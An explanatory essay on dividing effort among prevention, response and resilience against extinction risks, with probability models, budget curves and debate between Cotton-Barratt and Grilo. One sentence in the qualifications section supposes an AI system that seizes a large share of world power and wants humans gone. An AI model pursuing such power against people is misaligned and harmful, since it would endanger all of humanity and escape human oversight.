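# How to divide effort across the stages of catastrophe prevention: diminishing returns and neglectedness as a rule of thumb

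## What are the stages, and what is the rule of thumb?

Extinction risks are events or processes that could kill everyone, or leave survivors who never recover. Examples include a large asteroid impact, a nuclear war that ruins harvests for years, and a pandemic engineered in a laboratory. Any such catastrophe has to start, grow to global scale and then reach everyone, and people can try to stop it at each stage. Money and skilled people are scarce, so somebody has to decide how to divide them among the stages. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has offered the rule of thumb that if much work has gone into one stage and little into another, more work on the second may bring easy gains.

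Cotton-Barratt put the idea forward in February 2020, in a conversation with Arden Koehler for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is the recording, published that December. In his example, a terrorist group releases an engineered pandemic. People have done a lot to keep dangerous biological agents away from terrorists, but no technical work on how to slow such a pandemic after its release, which might require different methods from slowing a natural one. He said this "might be a clue that there could be low hanging fruit" at the second stage.

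Cotton-Barratt called it a clue, which is a reason to investigate but does not settle where the money should go. He said that the example was stylized and that he was no expert on the empirical side of these risks. Koehler then restated the point more sharply, saying that it might be easier to halve the chance that an attack becomes a global catastrophe than to halve the chance that terrorists get hold of the pathogen. Cotton-Barratt agreed, but added that this "probably wouldn't start off being true". If nobody had yet done anything, keeping the pathogens out of reach would probably be the better use of money. The comparison now favors the later stage only because people have already put work into restricting access.

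### Origin, scaling, endgame

The stages come from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a January 2020 paper by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg. They started from the puzzle of how a process could kill everyone when societies tend to copy and scale up whatever helps people and discourage whatever harms them. For example, a useful gadget can spread to everyone within a few years, and governments ban lead paint once it turns out to be poisonous. A process that kills everyone must have got past a lot of this resistance, and the paper separates three points at which it could have done so.

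- **Origin.** Something begins to cause serious damage. The defence here is *prevention*, which makes it less likely that the catastrophe happens at all. People have to do it in advance.
- **Scaling.** The damage grows into a global catastrophe, severe enough that it might threaten the future of civilisation. The defence is *response*.
- **Endgame.** The global catastrophe kills everyone, or leaves too little for the survivors to recover from. The defence is *resilience*.

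Koehler asked why the endgame is a separate stage from scaling, since both seem to involve harm to more and more people. Cotton-Barratt answered with the example of a disease that kills 10% of those who catch it, which could spread to everyone in the world and still leave 90% alive. Something lethal to every city-dweller would kill more than half of humanity and spare the rest. To kill everyone, a process has to reach people everywhere, including in remote places, and the way it spread through cities may not work there.

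The engineered virus illustrates all three stages. It originates with a small group that intends harm, so prevention means reducing how many people want to do this and how many can, for instance by combating extremism or restricting access to dangerous information. After its release, the virus spreads by itself from a small outbreak to a large one. That gives people time to respond, and because epidemics grow exponentially, an early response can achieve much more than a late one. If the response fails and the virus spreads worldwide, it still has to reach disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples. It can do that only if human carriers bring it to them, perhaps because a long incubation period lets it travel before anyone notices. Even if some people survive, their collapsed society could fail to rebuild and later succumb to another catastrophe that an advanced society would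 have avoided easily.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors concede that the boundaries between stages "aren't crisp" and that one activity may help at several stages, though they think most activities help mainly at one. A stockpile of good protective masks could plausibly help at several. It would slow an outbreak, keep essential workers alive if the outbreak went global, and might even make an attack look less worthwhile. Anyone comparing the effort at different stages has to decide where to count the masks, and that choice can change the result of applying the rule.

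*Response* also has a broader meaning in the paper than in disaster management. UNDRR's *Response* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, restricts the term to actions directly before, during or immediately after a disaster, which is close to what most people mean by disaster relief. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count anything that may keep a catastrophe from becoming a global one, including preparations years ahead that disaster managers would call mitigation. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), for example, lists hazard-resistant construction. So technology to slow an engineered pandemic belongs to the response stage even if researchers finish it long before any attack. Figures for government spending on "disaster response" would therefore leave out much of what matters at the second stage. *Resilience*, by contrast, is narrower in the paper than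 in ordinary use. It usually refers to humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe and survive in the long term, and a town's ability to rebuild quickly after a flood is at most a small part of that.

### The probability of getting through

A *breakthrough probability* is the chance that a risk gets past one stage, given that it has passed the earlier ones. For a given risk and period, say up to 2100, c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe at all. If it does, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and if that happens, e is the probability that it ends in extinction. The probability p that this risk causes human extinction is then

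p = c × g × e.

If c = 10%, g = 20% and e = 5% (invented numbers), the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, and the chance of extinction, p, is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. If a research programme cut g from 20% to 10%, p would fall to one in two thousand. Halving c or e would have the same effect on p, so we should compare proportional reductions.

The 5% in the example is the chance of extinction once a global catastrophe has already happened, not the overall chance of extinction. Multiplying the probabilities does not assume that the stages are independent, because g and e already take the earlier failures into account. (Whether work on one stage leaves the other two probabilities unchanged is a separate question.) Many frightening hazards contribute little to p because a single very small factor is enough to keep the product low. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues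 conclude that the most concerning risks are those with a realistic chance of getting past all three defences.

### Some terms from economics

The formula gives the value of a reduction at each stage, but not the effort needed to achieve it. The rule of thumb is mostly about that effort.

The *marginal return* of a stage is the extra risk reduction that the next unit of money or work buys there. It can be low even where past work has been very successful, because there may be little left to do. *Diminishing returns* means that each further unit achieves less than the one before, usually because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours compares this to picking fruit from a tree, where people start with the fruit they can reach and then find each meal harder to get. The *low-hanging fruit* of an area are its cheapest and most effective opportunities.

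*Neglectedness* is how few resources a stage receives, counting those it will receive anyway. A stage to which a government has just promised a large programme is not neglected, even if nobody has spent any money on it yet. People mostly apply the word to whole problems. The essay *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* applies it to particular solutions, and we can apply it to stages in the same way. For example, pandemic prevention may receive plenty of money overall while one of its stages receives almost none.

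*Tractability*, written α, is how much a given percentage increase in resources reduces a stage's breakthrough probability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines a closely related measure, solvability, as the fraction of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it.

Because that definition uses percentages, the effect of a given sum depends on how much a stage already has. An extra million dollars doubles the budget of a stage that has one million, but adds only 1% to the budget of a stage that has a hundred million. If both stages are equally tractable, the million buys a far larger proportional reduction at the first. The rule of thumb is therefore to favor the more neglected stage, but it can fail when the stages are not equally tractable. A stage may have a tiny budget because capable people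 looked at it and found nothing that would help. In that case α is close to zero, and extra money will achieve little however neglected the stage is.

### The paper's claim and the interview's rule

The rule is different advice from the paper's claim about how to divide a large budget. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend a substantial share for all three defences where each has a decent chance of stopping a risk. They write that it may be right to begin with a single stage, but once the easiest gains there have been made, spending on another stage becomes equally worthwhile. A small budget may run out before that point, so they hold that spreading the budget across stages tends to be optimal "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total".

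The interview's rule is about where to look next, given where effort has gone so far. Part of it came from the conversation, when Koehler suggested that the rarity of medium and large disasters is a sign of strong early defences, so work on later defences might achieve more. Cotton-Barratt basically agreed and said the paper had not made this point explicitly.

Suppose a foundation has one million dollars to spend on reducing some risk, and the world has already spent billions on preventing it and next to nothing on responding to it. Under the rule of thumb, the foundation should put the whole million into response, provided that there is something useful to do there. Someone who had taken only the word "spread" from the paper might instead split the money three ways. The rule is right in this case, and the paper's reasoning supports it, because returns at a stage diminish with the total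 spent on that stage, whoever paid. If many small funders each give to the most neglected stage, together they will produce the spread that the paper recommends.

The rule also needs much less information than the paper's method, which requires a planner to estimate how many times each of c, g and e could be halved for a given sum. A planner using the rule only needs to know roughly who has been working on what. People can therefore use it even if they have no idea what g is for an engineered pandemic, but we should expect mistakes because it uses so little information.

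### Cotton-Barratt's qualifications

In the interview published by Koehler and colleagues, Cotton-Barratt made one clear exception, for stages that a risk is almost certain to pass. A lot of work might reduce the chance of passing a stage from 10% to 5%. At a stage where the chance is 99.99%, the same amount of work might reduce it to 99.98%. That doubles the chance of stopping the risk at that stage but barely reduces the probability of extinction. It may not be worth investing in such a stage at all, however few people work on it.

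Koehler was not convinced, because a very high probability might only mean that nobody has tried to lower it, in which case a first serious attempt could cut it in half. Cotton-Barratt admitted that he was relying on a number of assumptions and did not "feel super confident" about how closely his example would hold. He still defended the general pattern because near-certain outcomes are often overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each sufficient and removing one leaves the others in place. Koehler's objection still has force, because when a stage has a high breakthrough probability and nobody working on it, it may be hard to tell from outside whether it can't be defended or just hasn't been.

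He gave one case in which he would not work on the final stage. In this scenario, which he called a cartoon, a single AI system gains a large share of the world's power and does not want humans around. By the final stage, an adversary may be deliberately trying to cause extinction, so he would put the effort into stopping the trouble from starting and keeping it small if it does.

He was also unsure why the later stages should be neglected. His first suggestion was that the world has little experience of very large disasters, and so has weaker established incentives to prepare for them. When Koehler replied that the worst disasters ought to give people the strongest incentives, he agreed that the losses would be largest, but said that whoever does the work gets only a small part of the benefit because it is shared by everybody. Storing food in one's own house is different, because the benefit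 stays at home. He added that people have limited attention and give it to the kinds of disaster they have seen. He said he did not know how far to trust the argument about incentives.

Koehler noticed that his exception might conflict with the rule. If near-certain stages are hard to improve, perhaps the best plan is to keep strengthening the first defence, which already seems to work well. Cotton-Barratt did not think this follows. Suppose a pathogen can escape from a laboratory only if a series of safeguards all fail. Halving the chance that one of them fails halves the chance of an escape, whether there are three safeguards or nine, so a very safe stage is not necessarily easier to improve than a fairly safe one. Stages that nobody has ever seen in operation have no track record, so people have to rely on general judgement about how hard the problem would be. He thought work on these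 stages could still be worthwhile, as long as it has a decent chance of making a real difference to the risk and there is no strong argument that the stage is hopeless.

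## How should improvements at different stages be compared?

Cotton-Barratt's point about laboratory safeguards holds because the chances of failure multiply, and the same is true of the three stages. Since p = c × g × e, halving any one factor halves p. More generally, a programme that lowers any one factor by a fraction r lowers p by the same fraction, whatever the other two are.

This helps because someone with a plan for responding to engineered pandemics may have no idea how likely an attack is (c), or how likely a global pandemic is to kill everyone (e). If they can argue that their plan would contain one in five of the outbreaks that would otherwise go global, they can conclude that it lowers g, and therefore p, by a fifth.

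### Why percentage points mislead

People often describe improvements in percentage points, and by that measure the stages are no longer equivalent. Suppose, for illustration, that c = 10%, g = 50% and e = 90%, so that p is 4.5%. Taking five percentage points off each probability in turn reduces p by very different amounts.

| Cut of five points | New value of p | Proportional fall in p |
|---|---|---|
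| c from 10% to 5% | 2.25% | 50% |
| g from 50% to 45% | 4.05% | 10% |
| e from 90% to 85% | 4.25% | about 5.6% |

In general, cutting a breakthrough probability q by d lowers p by the fraction d/q, so a cut of a given size in percentage points lowers p most at the stage where q is lowest. Equivalently, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, an absolute change at one stage is worth more if the probabilities at the other two are large. In the example, a catastrophe that starts has a 45% chance of ending in extinction, so it is very valuable to stop one from starting. Cutting e by five percentage points helps only if a global catastrophe happens, which has just a 5% chance.

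This could easily mislead a foundation comparing proposals. Suppose a resilience project would cut e from 90% to 70%, and a prevention project would cut c from 10% to 5%. The prevention project lowers p by 50%, while the resilience project lowers it by about 22%. Yet the resilience project may sound more impressive, because its backers could truthfully say that it cuts e by 20 percentage points and triples humanity's chance of surviving a global catastrophe, from 10% to 30%.

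The foundation ultimately wants the largest absolute fall in p. Comparing proportional reductions gives the right ranking within one risk only because its three stages share the same p, so the method doesn't work across different risks. If one risk has a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction and another has a one in 100,000 chance, halving the probability at one stage of the larger risk does a hundred times as much good as doing the same for the smaller one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't settle how to divide money between risks. They suggest that later researchers could write a separate product for each risk and make assumptions about how each probability responds to spending. In such a model, food reserves that help after both an asteroid strike and a nuclear war would get credit for the fall in p for each risk.

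### Counting halvings

For a single risk, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose asking which of c, g and e we can halve the most times. Halvings are a useful unit because they add up across stages. Two halvings of c leave a quarter of the original p, and so does one halving each of c and g. Smaller improvements count as fractions of a halving. A 30% reduction is worth about half a halving, since two of them leave 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the original probability.

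If a sum of money could halve c twice or g once, it should go to c. It makes no difference to this comparison which of the two was larger to begin with. In the conversation published by Koehler and colleagues, Koehler drew the conclusion that the stage with the highest breakthrough probability is not always the one to work on, because it may be harder to reduce by the same proportion. (Further halvings at one stage usually cost more than the earlier ones, so the answer can change as the budget grows.)

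The paper also makes Cotton-Barratt's exception for stages that a risk is almost certain to pass, applying it to g in the case of a large asteroid. The chance of success shows why a probability close to 100% may be hard to halve. Halving c from 10% to 5% means raising the success rate of prevention from 90% to 95%, whereas halving e from 90% to 45% means raising humanity's chance of surviving a global catastrophe from 10% to 55%. Halving a probability of 99.99% would turn almost certain failure into roughly even odds.

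In the interview, Cotton-Barratt suggested thinking about these differences in *log odds*. To get the log odds of a 60% probability, we write it as odds of three to two and take the logarithm of that ratio. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 1% to 2% is a similar distance to going from 10% to 20%, from 80% to 90% or from 98% to 99%. He finds this scale more intuitive for thinking about whatever produces the probabilities, but he still uses ordinary arithmetic for their effects.

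We can use it to estimate how far away a halving is. Halving a probability q divides its odds by (2 − q)/(1 − q), which is about 2.1 when q is 10%, 3 when q is 50%, 11 when q is 90%, and about 10,000 when q is 99.99%. The distance is the logarithm of this factor, so it is about 3.2 times as great at 90% as at 10%, and about 12 times as great at 99.99%. If equal distances took equal effort, halving e in the example would therefore be about three times as hard as halving c. That is a disadvantage of working on e, but it does not rule it out.

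The comparison depends entirely on the assumption that equal distances take equal effort, which isn't a theorem. When Koehler asked whether the pattern was a mathematical fact or a claim about the world, Cotton-Barratt said it was "somewhere in the middle". He explained it with five ten-sided dice. Suppose people escape a disaster only if all five dice show a one, so the chance of disaster is 99.999%. A safety measure then lets one of the dice show any number from one to five. Escape becomes five times as likely, but the chance of disaster only falls to 99.995%.

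Suppose instead that the disaster happens only if four of the dice show a ten and the fifth shows a nine or a ten, which has a probability of 0.002%. If a safety measure changes the fifth die so that only a ten counts, the risk halves. The measure improves a single die in both cases, but it achieves far more in the second because all five dice have to go wrong to cause the disaster, whereas in the first any one of them can cause it.

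The dice analogy fits some stages better than others, so a planner needs to know why a probability is high as well as how high it is. If famine, disease and later conflict would each be enough to kill everyone after a global catastrophe, solving one of them will hardly change e. But if e is 90% because of a single cause, such as a food shortage that a stockpile would fix, one programme might halve it fairly easily.

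### When smaller disasters matter too

So far we have considered only extinction. Cotton-Barratt told Koehler that caring only about extinction would be "a slightly weird position", and that most people would correctly find a pandemic that killed 10% of the world's population horrifying. If we also want to avoid disasters like that, halving c is no longer equivalent to halving e.

To see by how much, let D1 be the harm a catastrophe does if it never becomes global, D2 the extra harm if it does, and D3 the further harm if it ends in extinction. The chance of suffering D1 is c, the chance of suffering D2 as well is c × g, and the chance of suffering all three is c × g × e. The expected loss, which is the average loss once we weight each harm by its probability, is therefore

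L = c·D1 + c·g·D2 + c·g·e·D3.

Since c appears in every term, halving it halves the whole loss. Halving g halves only the last two terms, and halving e halves only the last. So an equal proportional reduction is always worth at least as much at an earlier stage as at a later one, and the size of the difference depends on the harms.

In an invented example, c and g are each 10%, e is 1%, and D1, D2 and D3 are one million, one billion and eight billion deaths, which together slightly exceed today's population. The three terms are then 100,000, 10 million and 800,000 expected deaths, totaling 10.9 million. Halving c reduces expected deaths by 5.45 million, halving g by 5.4 million, and halving e by only 0.4 million.

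Prevention and response are almost equally valuable in this example because nearly all the expected deaths come from catastrophes that go global, and either defence can stop those. Resilience is much less valuable because most of the global catastrophes leave survivors, and lowering e doesn't save the billion people who die anyway. Halving g is worth 13.5 times as much as halving e.

That doesn't mean response should get 13.5 times as much money, because how much a small grant reduces a probability also depends on the stage's existing budget. If response and resilience are equally tractable, a grant to resilience would still do more good when resilience has less than about 7% of response's budget. The rule of thumb is therefore still useful to people who care about ordinary disasters, but a late stage has to be more neglected before it becomes the better choice.

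The value of e matters a great deal, and nobody knows it. Koehler asked Cotton-Barratt a closely related question: how likely would humanity be to die out after civilisation had collapsed? He thought that after several years of work with a good team, he might plausibly end up with a figure above 10% or below 0.1%. Survivors may struggle to repeat the industrial revolution once the fossil fuels are gone, though they would find a lot of refined metal lying around. If we use his two figures for e and keep the other numbers, halving e prevents four million expected deaths at 10% but only 40,000 at 0.1%. Halving g prevents nine million at 10% and about five million at 0.1%. The expected benefit of improving resilience therefore changes a hundredfold between those two figures, while the benefit of improving response less than doubles.

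### Counting future lives

The example counts only people who die in the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that on many moral views extinction would be far worse than those deaths alone, because it would also prevent all future generations and everything of value they could have created. If so, D3 should include those losses and could be much larger than eight billion.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a general view of this kind in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that in today's most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits there than in the near future. For someone who accepts this, the extinction term can easily dominate the expected loss. When it does, halving c, g or e is worth nearly the same, because each reduces that term equally.

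Counting future lives and keeping the other numbers as before, halving e is worth 90% as much as halving g once D3 reaches 900 billion lives, a little over a hundred times the present population. The table uses ten trillion, again only as an illustration. Its last row adds a complication to D2.

| Expected lives saved, in millions | Halving c | Halving g | Halving e |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 counts only deaths (8 billion) | 5.45 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
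| D3 counts 10 trillion future lives | 505.05 | 505 | 500 |
| As above, but a global catastrophe costs 1% of the future even if people survive | 1,000.05 | 1,000 | 495 |

The middle row restores the equality that held when only extinction counted. Many people would not accept that row's numbers, because they don't think it is an overwhelming moral loss if future people never exist. For them, D3 stays close to the number of deaths, and the top row is the better guide.

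The last row is a problem even for people who accept large numbers of future lives, because a global catastrophe could do lasting damage without killing everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that it may weaken humanity's defences, so that another catastrophe soon afterwards causes extinction when neither would have done so alone. Survivors might also rebuild a worse society. If this damage means losing an average of just 1% of the future, D2 rises by 100 billion lives, and halving e is worth only about half as much as halving g. The three stages are nearly equal only if D3 is huge and the long-term harm from survivable catastrophes is small by comparison.

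Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has questioned whether D3 should be so large. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (Grilo, 2024) describes a common calculation that multiplies a small reduction in extinction risk by the enormous expected value of the future. In his illustration, this implies that one dollar saves about 3 × 10³⁹ lives. He objects that the only obvious effect of averting extinction is to make worlds with almost no value less likely. It need not make extremely good futures much more likely, and he expects most of the probability to move to worlds only slightly better than those in which humanity dies out.

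Grilo's objection seems plausible at the endgame stage. If a food reserve saves a few thousand people after a global catastrophe, they will be living in a wrecked world, so it would be a mistake to credit the reserve with the full value of the future that humanity had before. The objection seems much less plausible for prevention. If someone deflects an asteroid, the world keeps whatever chance of a very good future it already had. So the objection is a reason to count fewer future lives when we assess resilience, but it gives us little reason to do so when we assess prevention.

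### Grilo's argument for weighting the early stages

Two months earlier, Grilo (2024) had criticised the paper's approach in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*. He agrees that equal proportional reductions in c, g and e have equal effects on the probability of extinction, but doubts that this probability is the right thing to measure. He would instead look at the value of saving a life in disasters of each size, including indirect effects on the long-term future, and weight it by how likely disasters of that size are. He predicts that this value is higher for the early defences, because they deal with less severe disasters that happen more often. He concludes that prevention may deserve the most money, followed by response and then resilience.

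His argument uses a simple model. He measures the severity of a disaster by dividing the population at the start of a year by the population at the end, so a year in which nine-tenths of people die has a ratio of 10. He then makes three assumptions:

- The ratio follows a *power law*, which means that multiplying the severity by a given factor always reduces the chance of a disaster at least that severe by the same proportion.
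- The value of saving a life rises in proportion to the ratio, because each person makes a bigger difference to the future when there are fewer people.
- The cost of saving a life is the same at every severity.

The tail index measures how quickly the chance of a disaster falls as its severity rises. Grilo estimated it at 0.153 from a forecasting tournament in which skilled forecasters put the chance of losing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 9.05% and the chance of extinction at 1%. In his model, saving a life in a disaster that leaves a thousandth as many people is then about 35% as valuable as saving one in normal times, after allowing for how unlikely such a disaster is. With his own estimate of 0.1% for extinction, it is about 11.5% as valuable.

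Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that the paper was explicitly about reducing the risk of human extinction. He agreed that society should "skew towards prioritizing response and especially prevention" compared with the balance that aim alone would give, since these also serve many other values. The expected-loss formula gives the same result when D1 and D2 are large. The paper's advice is therefore for someone with a narrower goal than a government normally has.

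They disagreed about long-term effects. Grilo answered that his measure was meant to include them, such as a lower risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt thought that someone mainly interested in extinction should analyse it directly, and called working through proportional changes in population "weirdly indirect". Grilo said he wanted to model the overall effect of saving lives, and that anyone who thought extinction especially bad could make the value assigned to saving a life rise faster with the severity of the catastrophe.

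Cotton-Barratt also worried about how much depended on the power law. It makes the largest disasters very unlikely, but some of them may have causes that never show up in the record of smaller ones, such as powerful new technology. Grilo replied that extrapolating from the record can also overstate the risk, since very large wars and solar storms are rarer than a power law would predict. Neither could settle this because, as Cotton-Barratt noted, there are no data on catastrophes that kill a large fraction of humanity.

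Another commenter, Stan, raised a further problem with the model about a related example on wars. Grilo's measure compares disasters of exactly one size with disasters of exactly another, but real programmes work across a range of sizes. For instance, a treaty might prevent wars that would kill between 100,000 and a million people. Grilo conceded that it may be better to think of programmes as covering ranges. Doing so greatly reduced the advantage of working on small wars but did not remove it, because the tail index for war deaths is high, at about 1.6.

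For the whole population the index is far lower, and using ranges reverses the result. With an index of 0.153, disasters that leave between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the population alive are about half as likely as those that leave between a tenth and a hundredth, but Grilo assumes that each life saved in the more severe range is worth a hundred times as much. If a programme for either range would save the same number of lives when needed, the one for the more severe range is worth about 49 times as much in expectation. With his own lower estimate of extinction risk, it is still worth about 24 times as much.

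Grilo's assumptions therefore don't show that concern for the long-term future favors the early stages. The better argument for giving those stages more weight, which Cotton-Barratt accepted, is that prevention and response also save people from disasters that humanity would have survived. How much more weight they should get depends on how many people those disasters would kill, how much lasting damage they would do, and how many future lives we count in D3.

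## When do diminishing returns favour spreading the budget?

The best way to split a budget also depends on how quickly returns diminish at each stage, whatever weight a planner gives to smaller disasters and future lives. The calculation is simplest when the only goal is to lower p for a single risk and work at one stage doesn't change the other two probabilities.

Suppose a foundation has divided its money among prevention, response and resilience. If one more dollar for response would lower g by a larger proportion than the last dollar for prevention lowered c, the foundation can reduce p by moving that last dollar to response. It should keep moving money until the next dollar would buy the same proportional reduction at every stage it funds. A stage should receive nothing only if its first dollar would buy no larger a reduction than the next dollar at the funded stages.

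In symbols, let R be the total resources at a stage, whoever supplies them, and let q(R) be the breakthrough probability that results. The next dollar lowers q by the fraction

h(R) = −q′(R) / q(R),

where q′ is the slope of the curve, which is negative because q falls as R rises. At the best split, h has the same value at every funded stage and is no higher at any unfunded one.

A bad split can also meet this condition. If two stages are identical, an equal split gives them the same h, even when it is the worst way to divide the money. To tell a good split from a bad one, we need to know whether h falls or rises as a stage receives more money.

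### Why ordinary diminishing returns are not enough

The invented stage below has diminishing returns in the usual sense, because each million dollars lowers q by fewer percentage points than the previous million did.

| Total spent | q | Fall in percentage points | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | | |
| $1 million | 28% | 12 | 30% |
| $2 million | 18% | 10 | 36% |
| $3 million | 10% | 8 | 44% |
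| $4 million | 4% | 6 | 60% |

The proportional falls still get larger, because q shrinks faster than the gains do. If a planner had $4 million for two such stages, an even split would bring q down to 18% at each, and a risk would have a 3.24% probability of getting past both. Putting all the money into one stage would bring its q down to 4% and leave the other at 40%, so the probability would be 1.6%, about half as much.

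Spreading the budget is worthwhile only if each further halving at a stage costs more than the last. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give "the familiar phenomenon of diminishing marginal returns" as their reason for funding all three defences. Since they count progress in halvings, they may have meant that halvings become more expensive. But that is a stronger assumption than ordinary diminishing returns, and it needs its own argument.

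*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives a computer security example of diminishing returns. A system's owner chooses from a list of protections, each of which has a price and multiplies the chance of a breach by some factor. If the protections work independently and the owner buys the best value first, each halving of the chance of a breach costs at least as much as the one before.

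By the same reasoning, a bigger budget reaches more stages. Suppose successive halvings cost $1 million, $3 million and $10 million at prevention, $2 million and $6 million at response, and $5 million and $15 million at resilience. A planner can buy the cheapest halvings first across all three stages. With $1 million, only prevention gets money. With $3 million, response also gets its first halving, and with $11 million, so does resilience.

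This argument assumes that the buyer can tell which protections are the best value and can buy part of one if there isn't enough money for all of it. It also fails if one protection makes another redundant, or makes a previously useless one useful.

### Five curves

The simplest curve is a straight line, q = q0 − aR, where q0 is the probability before any spending and a is how much each unit of spending R lowers it. Suppose eight laboratories hold a dangerous pathogen, each adds five percentage points to the chance of an escape, and persuading any one of them to destroy its samples costs $1 million. Halving the chance from 40% to 20% costs $4 million, the next halving costs $2 million, and the one after that costs $1 million. Another $1 million removes the risk entirely. When each halving costs less than the last, the planner should put the whole budget into the stage where the first dollar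 buys the largest proportional reduction. If the stages are identical, splitting the budget evenly between them is the worst choice.

If q falls *exponentially* with spending at each stage, q = q0·exp(−kR), every halving of q costs the same amount, about 0.69/k. The extinction probability then depends on spending only through the sum k₁R₁ + k₂R₂ + k₃R₃, so every dollar should go to the stage with the largest k, whatever the budget. If the stages have equal k, the split makes no difference. The same is true in *Morshed* (2020), a model of security spending in interdependent systems, where the chance that an attack succeeds along a given path depends only on the total spent along it, provided the defender judges probabilities correctly.

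Lelarge describes another exponential curve, from earlier work by Gordon and Loeb, in which k depends on how good the defence was to begin with. A set amount of money has the same effect as adding a second, independent copy of the existing defence. That would cut a 10% failure rate to 1%, but a 90% failure rate only to 81%. Halving the failure rate costs about 22 times as much starting from 90% as from 10%, compared with 3.2 times as much on the log-odds scale. On this curve, Cotton-Barratt's exception for near-certain stages would be even stronger than he suggested.

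A *power law*, q = A·R^(−α), leads to a very different division of the budget. Here α is the tractability of the stage, so 1% more resources lowers q by about α%, and the next dollar lowers it by the fraction α/R. This fraction is the same at every stage when the planner divides the money in proportion to α. If α is 0.3 for prevention, 0.2 for response and 0.1 for resilience, a total of $60 million divides into $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. Another $1 million at any stage would then lower p by about 1%. The division does not depend on the constant A, which sets how high the probability is.

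On this curve, each halving multiplies the resources needed by 2^(1/α), which is about 10 when α is 0.3, 32 when it is 0.2, and 1,024 when it is 0.1. The exact split matters much less. Giving each stage $20 million would leave p only about 5% higher than the best division would, but reversing the best order, with $10 million for prevention and $30 million for resilience, would leave it about 25% higher.

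The power law can't be right for a stage with no resources, because it makes q infinite and the first dollar infinitely useful. A version that Lelarge mentions avoids this by using q = q0/(1 + aR)^α, which starts at q0. If a = 1, with R in millions of dollars, and the three values of α stay the same, the first half-million should go entirely to prevention. Response should then get a share, and resilience should get nothing until the total passes $3 million. With $60 million, prevention gets $30.5 million, response $20 million and resilience $9.5 million, almost the same as before.

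Some stages have an *irreducible floor*, a part of the probability that the available methods can't reduce. Better laboratory security, for example, may stop thefts of a pathogen but do nothing about a government that makes its own. Suppose q starts at 50%, 10 points of that are the floor, and each $10 million halves the rest. No amount of spending can then bring q below 10%. If each $40 million spent on another stage halves that stage's probability, the planner should switch to it after spending about $36 million on the first, when q is a little over 13%. If every stage has a floor, a large enough budget should be spread across all the stages.

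### Thresholds and fixed costs

With a *threshold*, q doesn't change until R reaches some minimum. A vaccine may need a factory and a distribution system before it protects anybody, so increasing the funding for these from $1 million to $2 million achieves nothing by itself. If each of three stages needs $50 million before anything works, dividing $60 million equally among them wastes it all. That split still satisfies the equal-marginal condition, because an extra dollar would achieve nothing at any stage.

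The planner therefore has to compare whole plans as well as small changes. The same difficulty arises in *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022), which models sensors in an outer and an inner layer. Its formula for the expected detection rate is generally neither convex nor concave, so a budget split that no small change would improve may still be far from the best one.

Research has fixed costs too. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns over some ranges of size. At least some of the groups would have gained from growing.

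Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can make expected returns diminish smoothly. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem yields nothing until people have done a certain amount of work, but that nobody knows how much. If the cost is between $1 million and $64 million, and is equally likely to fall in each of the six doublings in that range, then each doubling of spending adds one-sixth to the chance of success. The actual result will be all or nothing, but the expected return rises smoothly with spending, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

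In the same essay he considers a *Pareto distribution*, a standard way to describe a quantity of unknown scale. After z units of work without success, the next unit succeeds with probability α/z. If success would close a stage completely, this is the same as the power law above, so a planner who knows almost nothing about how hard each stage is could reasonably divide the money as if the power law held.

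That no longer works when part of the cost is known. If a project consists of a scientific puzzle and then a routine job that will certainly cost $1 billion, spending a few million can't complete it, however easy the puzzle turns out to be. (A few million might still persuade someone else to pay the rest.)

### Does a large budget make spreading best?

We can now test the claim by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues that spreading tends to be best if and only if the total budget is relatively large.

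| Curve | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | One stage | One stage |
| Exponential | One stage | One stage, unless the best ones tie |
| Pure power law | All stages | All stages |
| Power law with a finite start | One stage | All stages |
| Exponential with a floor | One stage | All stages |
| Threshold | One stage, if the money reaches the threshold | All stages, once the money covers every threshold |

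The claim holds for the last three curves but not the first three. It is true only if returns at a stage eventually fade and the first dollar at an untouched stage has a limited effect. Both conditions seem plausible for most stages, since programmes usually run out of good options and a single dollar rarely does much. Even when the claim holds, the amount that counts as "large" can vary widely. It was a little over $3 million for one set of invented numbers and $150 million for another.

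### The law of logarithmic returns

Measuring any of these curves for an extinction risk would be very hard, so the closest evidence comes from research in general. In *Part 4* of a series of posts for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many different problems, such as a scientific field or a set of policies to lobby for. Under this law, each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit. He meant this as a first approximation that holds over a reasonable range.

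To see why it might hold, suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost about $10 million and ten that cost about $100 million, and that solving any of them is equally valuable. Solving the first ten costs $10 million, the next ten $100 million, and the last ten $1 billion. Each group brings the same benefit as the one before but costs ten times as much.

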